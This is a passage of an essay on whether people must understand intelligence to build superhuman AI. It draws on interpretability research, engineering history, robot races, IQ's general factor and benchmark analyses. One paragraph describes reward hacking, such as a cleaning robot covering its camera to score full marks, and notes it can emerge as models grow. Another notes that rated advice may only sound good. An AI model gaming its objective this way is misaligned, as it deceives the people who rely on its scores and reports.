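The examples above are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method relies on a substitute model that doesn't match the original perfectly, and it doesn't explain the attention patterns, an important part of the network that determines which earlier words the model draws on. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language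 model*, Anthropic's blog post about the work, the researchers write that they don't understand how models do most of the things they do.

Work published in 2026 is more systematic, but the gap has not closed. Barez and colleagues warn that it may widen as models grow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. One hope is that AI systems could explain how models work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 partly artificial circuits whose function people already knew. The results were promising, but the main difficulty was checking whether an explanation was right.

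This ignorance is striking because researchers have far better access to a language model than to a brain. They can read every weight, record the activity of every unit, and run the same prompt repeatedly with one thing changed. Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their video game chip, and the standard methods of neuroscience still failed to explain it.

Language models are a counterexample to the claim that people can only build what they understand, though only for the abilities the models have. Even if people can build a machine that writes rhymes without a theory of rhyming, it doesn't follow that they can build one smarter than humans in every way without a theory of its abilities. Anyone who doubts that they can, however, needs to explain which abilities would require a theory and why.

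### Sutton's bitter lesson and Hinton's prediction

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, argued that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This usually helps at first, he wrote, but simpler general methods do better in the long run because they can use ever cheaper computing power. The two methods he meant were search (trying out huge numbers of possibilities) and learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would like their own insights to matter more.

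Chess illustrates his point. Given the rules and enough computing power, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath and colleagues, in an analysis mentioned by Nanda and colleagues, found that it picked up many human chess concepts during training and rediscovered opening theory that people had developed over centuries.

The lesson is a generalisation from past cases, and it leaves a role for human insight, since somebody had to invent the general methods and people still design the architectures. Sutton's examples also have clear measures of success. In chess and Go, the rules determine who won, and in speech recognition, a person can write down what the speaker said. It is less clear that the lesson applies where nobody can say what counts as success.

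Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, said in a lecture at University College Dublin that "it's quite possible that we still won't understand the brain" when machines become smarter than us. AIM reported the lecture under the headline *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain*, but "likely" is stronger than what he said.

Hinton's reason was that he had stopped believing neural networks would improve by becoming more like brains. He thinks digital networks already have an advantage over brains, because identical copies can share what they learn. A violinist cannot copy the skill into somebody else's head. Hinton also joked that he had spent his life trying to understand the brain with artificial neural networks, and that this had been a failure. His career is a small example of his claim, because the networks became useful even though they did not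 explain the brain. But his statement is an informed opinion about what might happen, and we can learn little from it about when.

Yann LeCun took a similar view when he led AI research at Facebook. *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (Robitzski, 2017) describes a panel at which the astronomer Janna Levin asked how we could generate an artificial mind when we don't understand the human one. LeCun answered that engineers can take inspiration from biology but shouldn't just copy it. Robitzski notes that much of the brain's complexity serves to assemble it in the womb and repair it throughout life, and a machine needs neither. LeCun also criticized the methods of the time, saying that researchers trained neural networks in "really stupid ways", quite unlike how humans and animals learn.

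### What if the target is wrong?

The best reply to this is that training needs a target that can be scored. In the example with one weight, somebody had to know that the answer was 6, and nobody can write down a similar number for intelligence. Without a theory of intelligence, we may choose the wrong target, and more computing power will then only make the machine better at the wrong task.

Artificial evolution would have the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it needs a "fitness function", a way of scoring each candidate, and that scoring typically takes more computation than any other step. To score a candidate mind, researchers might have to simulate how it develops, learns and thinks.

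The modular addition network shows how a target can mislead even in a simple case. Early in training, it had memorised the answers for every pair in its training set but did badly on all the others. It learned to add new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. In the researchers' experiments, this never happened when the network was trained only to score well on its examples. They had to add something that favoured simpler solutions, such as weight decay.

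In other cases, a system gets a high score without doing what its makers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot that got points whenever its camera detected no dirt could earn full marks by covering the camera. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding by Pan and colleagues that reward hacking can appear when a model is made as little as 30% larger. A target that worked well for a weak system may therefore fail for a stronger one.

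But natural selection is a counterexample here too. It favoured whatever left more surviving offspring, not intelligence itself. Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence often doesn't help an animal leave more offspring, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Human intelligence evolved anyway. A target that doesn't define intelligence can evidently still produce it, if intelligence helps to meet the target. Predicting the next word may be such a target, because the most reliable way to predict the next line of a worked solution in a physics textbook is to be able to do the physics.

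Natural selection has worked on every living thing, but very few lineages became clever. Grass, for example, leaves plenty of offspring without intelligence. So even if intelligence would help a machine meet its training target, that does not guarantee that training will produce it. There may be easier ways to score well, such as memorising the answers.

Unlike evolution, engineers can change what they select for when they dislike the result. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving candidates a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder, in an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning. Somebody still has to write the tests, and a theory of intelligence would help. It need not be a theory of the brain, and often no theory is needed. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program to see if it works, even if nobody knows how the author thought of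 it.

Many other things are harder to score. If a machine gives parents advice on raising a child, it may take twenty years to see how the child turns out, and people will still disagree about whether the advice was good. Makers can ask people to rate the advice instead, but the machine may then learn to give advice that only sounds good. Makers can avoid this problem by training the machine to copy what wise people have written, but it may not be able to surpass the work it copies.

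The argument that it is hard to choose a target is much stronger than the claim that people must understand an intelligence to build it, but it applies to some abilities far more than to others. If it is right, machines should improve faster at tasks where answers are easy to check than at tasks where people cannot agree on what a good answer would be.

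## Do vehicles that outrun legs show that machines can outthink brains?

Speed is one of the easiest abilities to measure, because it takes only a stopwatch and a known distance. Machines passed the human level long ago. In 2009 Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, averaging 37.6 km/h. In 1997 the jet-powered car ThrustSSC averaged 1,228 km/h over a mile of Nevada desert, about 33 times as fast. People who think a superintelligence is possible often argue from comparisons like this.

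1. Cars move faster than any runner, although they do not copy muscle.
2. Aircraft fly faster than any bird, although they do not flap.
3. So a machine can surpass a natural ability without copying the natural mechanism.
4. Thinking is a natural ability, and neurons are its mechanism.
5. Therefore a machine could surpass human thinking without copying neurons.

The conclusion combines two claims, that performance can exceed what evolved in nature and that a different mechanism can do the same job. Either could be true without the other. An artificial heart pumps blood without copying heart muscle, but it is still much worse than a healthy natural heart. Breeders have raised cows that give far more milk than any wild cow did, using the same organs.

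The comparison refutes the premise that nobody can surpass a natural ability without understanding how it works. John Cobb drove a car at 634 km/h in 1947, but biologists didn't work out until 1954 that a muscle shortens because tiny filaments inside it slide past one another. The premise could still hold for thinking, though, so step 5 depends on how similar thinking is to running and flying.

### What the builders had to understand

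Cobb's engineers knew little about muscle but a great deal about cars. A doubter could therefore say that builders need to understand their own machine, even if they don't need to understand the natural system it outperforms. The history of engineering partly supports this.

When the Montgolfier brothers launched their hot-air balloons in 1783, they thought that smoke lifted them, so they burned damp straw and wool to make plenty of it. A balloon rises because hot air is less dense than the cold air around it. The brothers could build a working balloon without knowing this because they had seen that a light bag rises over a fire and, coming from a family of papermakers, they knew how to make a big one.

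Steam engines also came before the theory that explains them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and in 1824 Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. However, scientists had shown in the 1600s that the atmosphere pushes hard on a piston with a partial vacuum behind it, and Newcomen's engine depended on this effect.

Carnot's theory later gave engineers a formula for the maximum efficiency of an engine, which they could not have found by tinkering. Nobody has a comparable formula for intelligence. Under Carnot's formula, an engine can turn at most 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature) of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For an engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%, whatever its design.

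The Wright brothers needed much more knowledge than the Montgolfiers. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated from published figures. The formula they used was

lift = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wings, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and k is a constant. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The Wrights concluded from their own glider trials that it was about 0.0033. They then built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of some 200 small model wings.

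Their 1903 aircraft had about 510 square feet of wing and weighed roughly 750 pounds with its pilot. If C is 0.5 and the air moves at 30 miles per hour, the corrected constant gives a lift of about 760 pounds, barely enough to hold it up. The old constant gives nearly 1,150 pounds, so a builder who trusted it would have made the wings about a third too small.

The online essay *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* draws nearly the opposite of the usual lesson from the Wrights. It points out that they spent a lot of time studying birds, and argues that a plane is more like a bird than a blimp, just as AI is more like a brain than an algorithm. The comparison has some merit, since neural networks began as a rough imitation of nerve cells. But the Wrights mainly learned a way of steering from birds. They saw birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and built wings that a pilot could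 twist. They did not need to know how a feather grows or how a flight muscle contracts.

None of these builders understood the natural version in any depth, but each knew reliably how their own machine behaved, from either a simple observation or months of measurement. Developers of language models are closer to the Wrights than to the Montgolfiers, because they have measured in detail how a network's error falls as they make the network larger and train it on more text. However, they cannot say what procedure the network has learned.

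### Does a complicated brain make the task harder?

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence about whether powerful AI is far off, although many people cite them as evidence that it is. He reasons that evolution would have produced these features even if a much simpler design could do the same work.

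Suppose that a simple network could match human intelligence if it were ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. Natural selection would still have worked against it, because such a brain would use ten times the energy and have trouble getting through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators many more chances. Selection would instead favour instincts and specialised parts that save neurons and learning time, and the human brain would look as complicated as it does now. If we should expect the brain to be baffling whether or not simple designs work, then the fact that it baffles us is not evidence about whether they work.

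Before the Wrights, people could not explain how buzzards glided for miles without flapping, because few realised that air moves upwards as well as sideways. People did not need that explanation to build aircraft. Kokotajlo adds that we still lack a full theory of flapping flight.

Kokotajlo also says that a better argument based on some feature of the brain would have to show that AI needs this feature, and that nobody will work out how to provide it soon after computers are large enough. For example, people learn from much less data than neural networks do. That difference alone is not enough, but a careful doubter could add that nobody can manage a company or lead an army a million times for practice, and that decades of research have not closed the gap. Kokotajlo thinks this is a good argument but does not accept it. He suspects that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly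 that flying machines would need the energy efficiency of birds.

Kokotajlo also has some evidence about timing. He guessed that the key variable for powered flight was an engine's power relative to its weight, and an assistant collected data on historical engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle by this measure. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. By analogy, human-level AI might arrive within a few years of people being able to train a network as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime. He calls this weak evidence and would like to know whether flight was typical.

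There are good reasons for his caution. Samuel Langley's aircraft, the Aerodrome, had an engine with over four times the power of the Wrights' at a similar weight, but it crashed into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew. This fits Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, because more than one team was close, but a light and powerful engine was clearly not enough. Kokotajlo also imagined that much stronger engines would let people fly a crude U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. A low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft stable, as he later admitted, so its builders would still have had to work out how to control it.

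Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging precedent. Physicists understand how the sun produces its energy and which variables matter, such as temperature, density and how long the hot gas stays together. Yet after about seventy years of work, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. Although people sometimes build things they don't understand, understanding something well doesn't guarantee that they can build it.

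Flight may also have been unusually easy to achieve. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, whereas only one living species has reached human-level intelligence. The difficulty of building a plane may therefore be a poor guide to the difficulty of building a mind.

### Speed, roads and stairs

In a conference talk, *The threats to computing science* (Dijkstra, 1984), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that the question of whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". This is a common answer to people who object that a computer only calculates and never really thinks. A nuclear submarine can travel at over 40 km/h, nearly five times as fast as the best sprint swimmers, whether or not we call that swimming.

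Dijkstra's remark disposes of an objection about the word "think", but it gives no reason to expect machines to become good at any particular task. Dijkstra himself did not believe in superior machines. In the same talk, he ridiculed analogies between computers and brains, and he called the belief that machines can do whatever we can do, only better and cheaper, a dogma.

A more serious difference is that speed is a single quantity. We can rank a runner, a horse and a car with the same stopwatch, but it is disputed whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale. The comparison does not strictly need one, since we can see that a machine is better than a person at chess and at translation without combining the two. But the stopwatch also gave engineers quick feedback. A carmaker who changed an engine could find out the same afternoon whether the car was faster. Somebody who trains a machine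 to advise parents cannot find out that quickly whether its advice has improved, so the success of vehicles is a better guide to abilities that are easy to check than to those that are not.

Vehicles also outrun legs on surfaces that people prepared for them. ThrustSSC set its record on a dry lake bed that is flat for miles, and it would be useless in a forest. Cars are fast partly because people build roads. AI likewise benefits from tasks that people have prepared, since a typed exam question with one right answer is much easier for it to handle than an argument between two neighbours about a fence.

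Once cars were useful, governments built extensive road networks for them, and companies may similarly rearrange office work so that machines can do more of it. A machine could become enormously useful this way without being smarter than humans in every way, because people could remain better at tasks that nobody had adapted for it.

Legs work better than wheels on stairs and rubble. A five-year-old can climb a staircase that would stop any sports car. The gap between machines and legs on stairs was not permanent, because in 1996 Honda presented P2, a humanoid robot that could walk up and down them. But that was 110 years after Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886.

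### Robots that race on legs

Since 2025, Beijing's E-Town district has held a half marathon (21.1 km) for humanoid robots alongside one for people. The robots race on legs over the same route as the human runners, separated from them by a barrier or kept in separate lanes.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with robots | 20 | More than 100 |
| Winning robot's time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
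| Winning robot's average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Time limit for robots | 4 h | 3 h 40 min |

Human runners easily beat the robots in the first half marathon to include both. Smithsonian Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Just Raced Alongside Human Runners in a World-First Half Marathon* gives the men's winning time as 1 hour 2 minutes. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, fell once, and its operators changed its batteries three times. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that only four of 21 robots finished within the time limit, and that one robot's head fell off and rolled along the ground. According to Newsday (2025), teams of human navigators, operators and engineers supported the robots along the course.

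A year later, a robot from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor ran a half-marathon faster than any human has. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) compares its time with the record of about 57 minutes that Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the month before. About 40% of the robots in the race, including Honor's, navigated the course on their own, and people steered the rest by remote control.

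Another Honor robot crossed the line sooner, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but under remote control. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised this robot's time to about 58 minutes. An official of the Chinese Institute of Electronics told the Belt and Road Portal that the rule was meant to encourage work on autonomous navigation.

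The complaint about wheels and roads only partly applies to these races, because the robot moved on two legs over the route that people ran. The races are good evidence that running speed is not capped by biological limits. They are weaker evidence that a different mechanism is enough, because Honor's engineers copied the proportions of outstanding athletes, including legs about 95 cm long, much as the Wrights borrowed the twisting wing. The engineers used their own machinery and a liquid-cooling system for the rest.

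The conditions still favoured the robots in some ways. The course was a known route, and the rules allowed battery swaps, which have no equivalent for a tired runner. Even so, Associated Press reports that one robot fell at the start line and another bumped into a barrier. The winner ran 21 km on a road faster than Kiplimo, but the race did not test whether it could cross a ploughed field or find its way around off the course.

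### Why a fleet is not an all-round mover

Vehicles as a group beat the human body on land, at sea and in the air, but no single vehicle beats it in all three. Cars sink, ships can't move on land, and an airliner needs a long runway. One could reply that a superintelligence may be a group of machines, so a fleet should count as one vehicle.

A fleet of vehicles still needs a person to plan the journey. Someone travelling from London to a mountain village in Nepal may need a train, a plane, a jeep and finally her own legs, and she has to decide when to change from one to the next. Similarly, if a person has to choose between specialised AI programs and connect their results, that person is still supplying the general intelligence. A fleet would be a fair model of superintelligence only if it included a machine that could also do the planning.

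The comparison may also understate the range of language models, since one network can write rhymes and answer questions about geography. An amphibious car is a closer parallel. It is usually worse than an ordinary car on the road and worse than a boat in the water, because a good hull makes a poor chassis. We cannot learn from vehicles whether neural networks are likewise worse at each task because they can do many.

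Birds are still better than aircraft at several things. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flew about 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania without landing, on stored body fat. Kokotajlo notes that planes are far less energy-efficient than birds. Planes also cannot repair themselves or reproduce. He treats these as things planes turned out not to need, which is right if the goal is to carry 300 passengers across an ocean.

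The vehicle analogy doesn't work if the question is whether machines can be better in every ability. After more than 120 years of development, aircraft are far ahead of birds in speed and load but still behind in other respects, such as perching on a branch, which is unimportant to an airline. If thinking machines develop as flying machines did, we should expect their abilities to be uneven too. They could still meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which allows a few gaps, but only if the abilities they lacked were just as unimportant to us.

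The comparison shows that people can greatly surpass a natural ability without understanding or copying how nature does it. This answers the simplest form of the doubt, but it does not show that one machine could surpass people across the whole range of thinking, and it is little help in predicting when that might happen. Running robots went from far behind the best humans to ahead of them in a single year, while stair-climbing robots came more than a century after the car, and fusion power has still not arrived. Unlike the vehicles in these comparisons, a machine that was good at thinking might also help to design its successor.

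## Is intelligence one quantity, and does it matter if it is not?

Many critics say that intelligence, unlike the speed of a vehicle, can't be measured with a single number, and some conclude that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. This objection doesn't depend on how well we understand the brain.

### The case against a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argues that there are many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is hopeless at most of what people do.

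In the same essay, Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This fits badly with his first claim, because if the prediction is meaningful, so is its opposite, and a machine that did everything better than us would be smarter than humans in an obvious sense. Having many dimensions of intelligence makes it hard to say which of two minds is smarter overall, but it isn't in itself a reason to think that no machine will surpass humans on every one.

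In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers more kinds of goals and environments. But there are a huge number of kinds, and there is no correct way to list or weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

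They also object to using people as the standard, because a test made up of things that people are good at will favour people. People easily learn to speak but find abstract logic hard, and they would do badly on a test of what dolphins are good at, such as navigating by echoes.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failings in unfamiliar ways. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. For example, a change to a photograph that is too small for people to see can make an image-labeling program call it something absurd. Critics often take such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

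Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but we can't infer much from this about what else they can do. Neither one exam result nor one silly mistake is enough to determine whether a machine is superintelligent.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun and his co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence isn't general either. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the best chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a computer, and a program that beats him isn't particularly difficult to write. Walking and seeing feel easy to us because our ancestors needed them to survive, but they proved harder for computers than chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

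Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis was making a weaker claim, that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure we can spell out step by step.

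LeCun and his co-authors answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine and say it would hardly matter if it were, because real people have limited time, memory and attention.

They are right that being able to do something in principle helps little in a competition. Anyone with a pencil and enough paper could do the calculations of a large neural network by hand, but at one multiplication per second, a trillion of them would take more than 30,000 years. Hassabis has a point too, because people have learned to prove theorems and land aircraft, which evolution did not prepare them to do, so any specialisation in humans is unusually broad.

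The dispute matters less to our question than it seems to. LeCun and his co-authors propose that AI research aim for a machine that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they do not expect machines to stay behind people. If people are specialists, that goal is narrower than being good at everything.

### The general factor in human test scores

The best evidence for a single scale comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or g.

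Researchers often measure general intelligence with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this mix, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Test batteries built separately by different researchers give almost the same factor, and it is a strong predictor of how people do at school and at work. A single score is therefore a useful summary of a person's abilities, although it leaves out about half of the differences.

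But the general factor need not be a single ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that it could arise from overlap between tests. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, half of what each one uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. If people take ten such tests, the first component will account for about (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variation. This is within the usual range for human test scores, even though none of the skills is general.

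Whatever its cause, the general factor describes differences among people. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so "size" is a useful summary of human bodies, but this doesn't tell us whether a kangaroo, with its short arms and long legs, has longer limbs overall than a person. Krakauer mentions evidence for a general factor in mice too, but the scale along which mice differ from one another need not be the same as the one for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that the puzzles in IQ tests indicate a wider capacity in one species at best. A machine that solves them may lack the other abilities that usually come with this skill in people.

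### A formula for intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that makes no reference to people:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure, such as a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is an environment, meaning a task that responds to what the agent does and gives it rewards. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer program could produce.
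- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.

Υ is the agent's total performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure to support their view that intelligence lies on a continuum from human-level machines to superintelligence. They do not apply it literally. Nobody could calculate it exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment.

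The formula puts every agent on one scale, but the scale depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program for each task differs between languages. Chess takes many lines of code in most languages, but somebody could design a language in which one short command produces the whole game. Chess would then be among the simplest tasks and count very heavily toward the score, so a program that can only play chess could score higher than a person. The difference in program length between any two languages has a limit, but a difference of only 20 bits changes a task's weight by a factor of about a million.

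Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could narrow the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, either by excluding all other tasks or by giving them less weight. This would make the score more relevant to us, but somebody would have to decide what interests humans and how much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say any such decision would be arbitrary.

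### Do AI models have a general factor?

Researchers have applied principal component analysis to AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ruan and colleagues (2024) did this for 77 language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the analysis with 32 benchmarks and found that five components accounted for about 97% of the variation, but these no longer matched clear topics.

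More recent results vary. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, compared with Krakauer's 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI reports that the first component accounts for only about half of the variation in its larger dataset. All these analyses find one dominant factor, and in most of them it is stronger than in people.

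But the dominant factor has several possible explanations besides a single underlying ability, and one is size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for the number of weights in a model, since larger networks do better at almost everything. When Kearns used a statistical model that treats size separately, the factor disappeared. That is a good reason not to call it "intelligence", but if making a network larger improves many abilities at once, developers trying to build a superintelligence still have a general method, even without a single ability underlying the improvements.

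Another explanation is that newer models are better than older ones at nearly every task. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining correlations were still all positive, so this improvement explains only part of the pattern.

Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. The second figure comes from only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm the change.

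Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that what remained was mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. The subtraction itself probably explains this average, which makes it weak evidence of trade-offs. His factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks that vary about equally, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the data.

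Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower it. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second component of the scores, nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of the time were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, which did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

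Epoch AI calls this weak evidence. If we live in a contingent world, developers would have to work on surpassing people in each domain separately. That would make superintelligence more expensive but not impossible.

We cannot use any of these analyses to place people on the models' scale. If one number determined every score, whoever had the higher number would do better on every test. A typical adult is worse than a language model at graduate-level chemistry but better at folding a shirt, so no single number can describe them both.

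### When the weights do not matter

Suppose we test three abilities and score each out of 100. A person scores 60 on all three. Machine A is a savant in Schneider's sense, and machine B is the same except that it scores much higher on the third ability.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 1:1:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
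| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 | 50.8 |
| Machine B | 95 | 90 | 65 | 83.3 | 74.2 |

With equal weights, machine A is smarter than the person. If the third ability counts four times as much as each of the others, A's average is (95 + 90 + 4 × 30)/6, or 50.8, and the person is smarter. They tie when the third ability counts about 2.17 times as much as each of the others. If the first two abilities are mathematics and coding and the third is understanding people, a software company and a hospice could reasonably disagree about whether A is smarter than the person.

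They would have to agree that machine B is ahead of the person. It leads by 35, 30 and 5 points, so its weighted average is higher whatever positive weights they give the three abilities.

B's lead also doesn't depend on how the testers award points. Averaging the scores means treating a point on one test as worth the same as a point on another, which is hard to justify for algebra and bedside manner. Suppose the testers mark the third ability more harshly, so that 60 becomes 20 and 65 becomes 22. The averages change, but B is still ahead on every test.

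The critics are therefore right that it is often arbitrary to call one mind smarter than another, but this is a problem for machine A, not machine B. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not need a single scale either, because it requires a list of the domains that matter but not a combined score. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, also argues that even if we call machines' abilities "different thinking styles" instead of higher intelligence, some sets of skills are still more effective than others at changing the world.

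### The No Free Lunch theorem

Kelly thinks nobody will build machine B. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, and that a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. LeCun and his co-authors make a similar argument using the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

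A weather example shows why. Suppose each day is either sunny (S) or rainy (R), and we want to predict the third day from the first two. There are eight possible sequences. The rule "the third day will be like the second" is right for four of them (SSS, RSS, SRR and RRR), and the opposite rule is right for the other four. If all eight are equally likely, both rules are right half the time, and so is any other rule.

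In reality, sunny days tend to follow sunny days, so the first rule does better. It does worse in imaginary worlds where the weather usually alternates. The theorem gives these worlds as much weight as ours, along with a vast number of worlds in which the past can't be used to predict the future.

The theorem therefore rules out a machine that is better than people on average over all possible problems, but not one that is better at every problem people actually face. The theorem also applies to brains, so a person is no better a thinker than a worm on average over all possible problems, even though people can outthink worms.

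*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on imaginary worlds. A system with limited energy can use more of it on each task when it has fewer tasks. An AI that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry will probably predict protein folding less well than one that does nothing else, unless it has specialised parts. Some language models already have such parts and send each piece of text to only a few of them.

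This is a good argument for building specialised machines, but it compares machines with the same resources, and a machine and a person need not have the same resources. Suppose a machine has 1,000 times a person's resources, uses them as well as the person does, and divides them evenly among 500 tasks. It can still devote twice as much to each task as a person who works only on that task. A general machine might lose to specialised programs at chess and at work on proteins, and still beat every person at both.

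The reply to Kelly adds that brains have to do many things a machine could skip. For example, much of human thinking is about getting along with a group, which sometimes conflicts with working out what is true. The reply also argues that if trade-offs between mental abilities were severe, people who are good at one would tend to be bad at others, but the general factor shows the opposite.

The general factor shows that trade-offs between abilities do not dominate the differences between people, but it doesn't show that there are none. People with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because they have more money, even though nobody can spend the same money on both. Similarly, some brains may be better at everything because they are healthier, while each one still faces trade-offs.

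### Will people always keep some lead?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict, without relying on the No Free Lunch theorem, that people will probably go on outperforming machines in some ways as long as machines have a different architecture from ours. They think machines are very unlikely to replicate every human capacity, because data and training methods also have limits. They therefore expect machines to be savants rather than to beat us at virtually everything.

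Some human strengths seem to come from the way our brains are built. A comedian can test a joke by noticing whether it makes her laugh, because her audience's brains are much like hers. A machine without such a brain has to learn from examples what people find funny.

A complete lead is also unlikely because there are so many abilities. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of leading people in each ability, independent of the others. With 100 abilities, the chance that it leads in all of them is about 37% (0.99 to the hundredth power), and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. Real abilities are related, so the true chances would be higher, but the more finely we divide abilities, the more likely we are to find one in which people lead.

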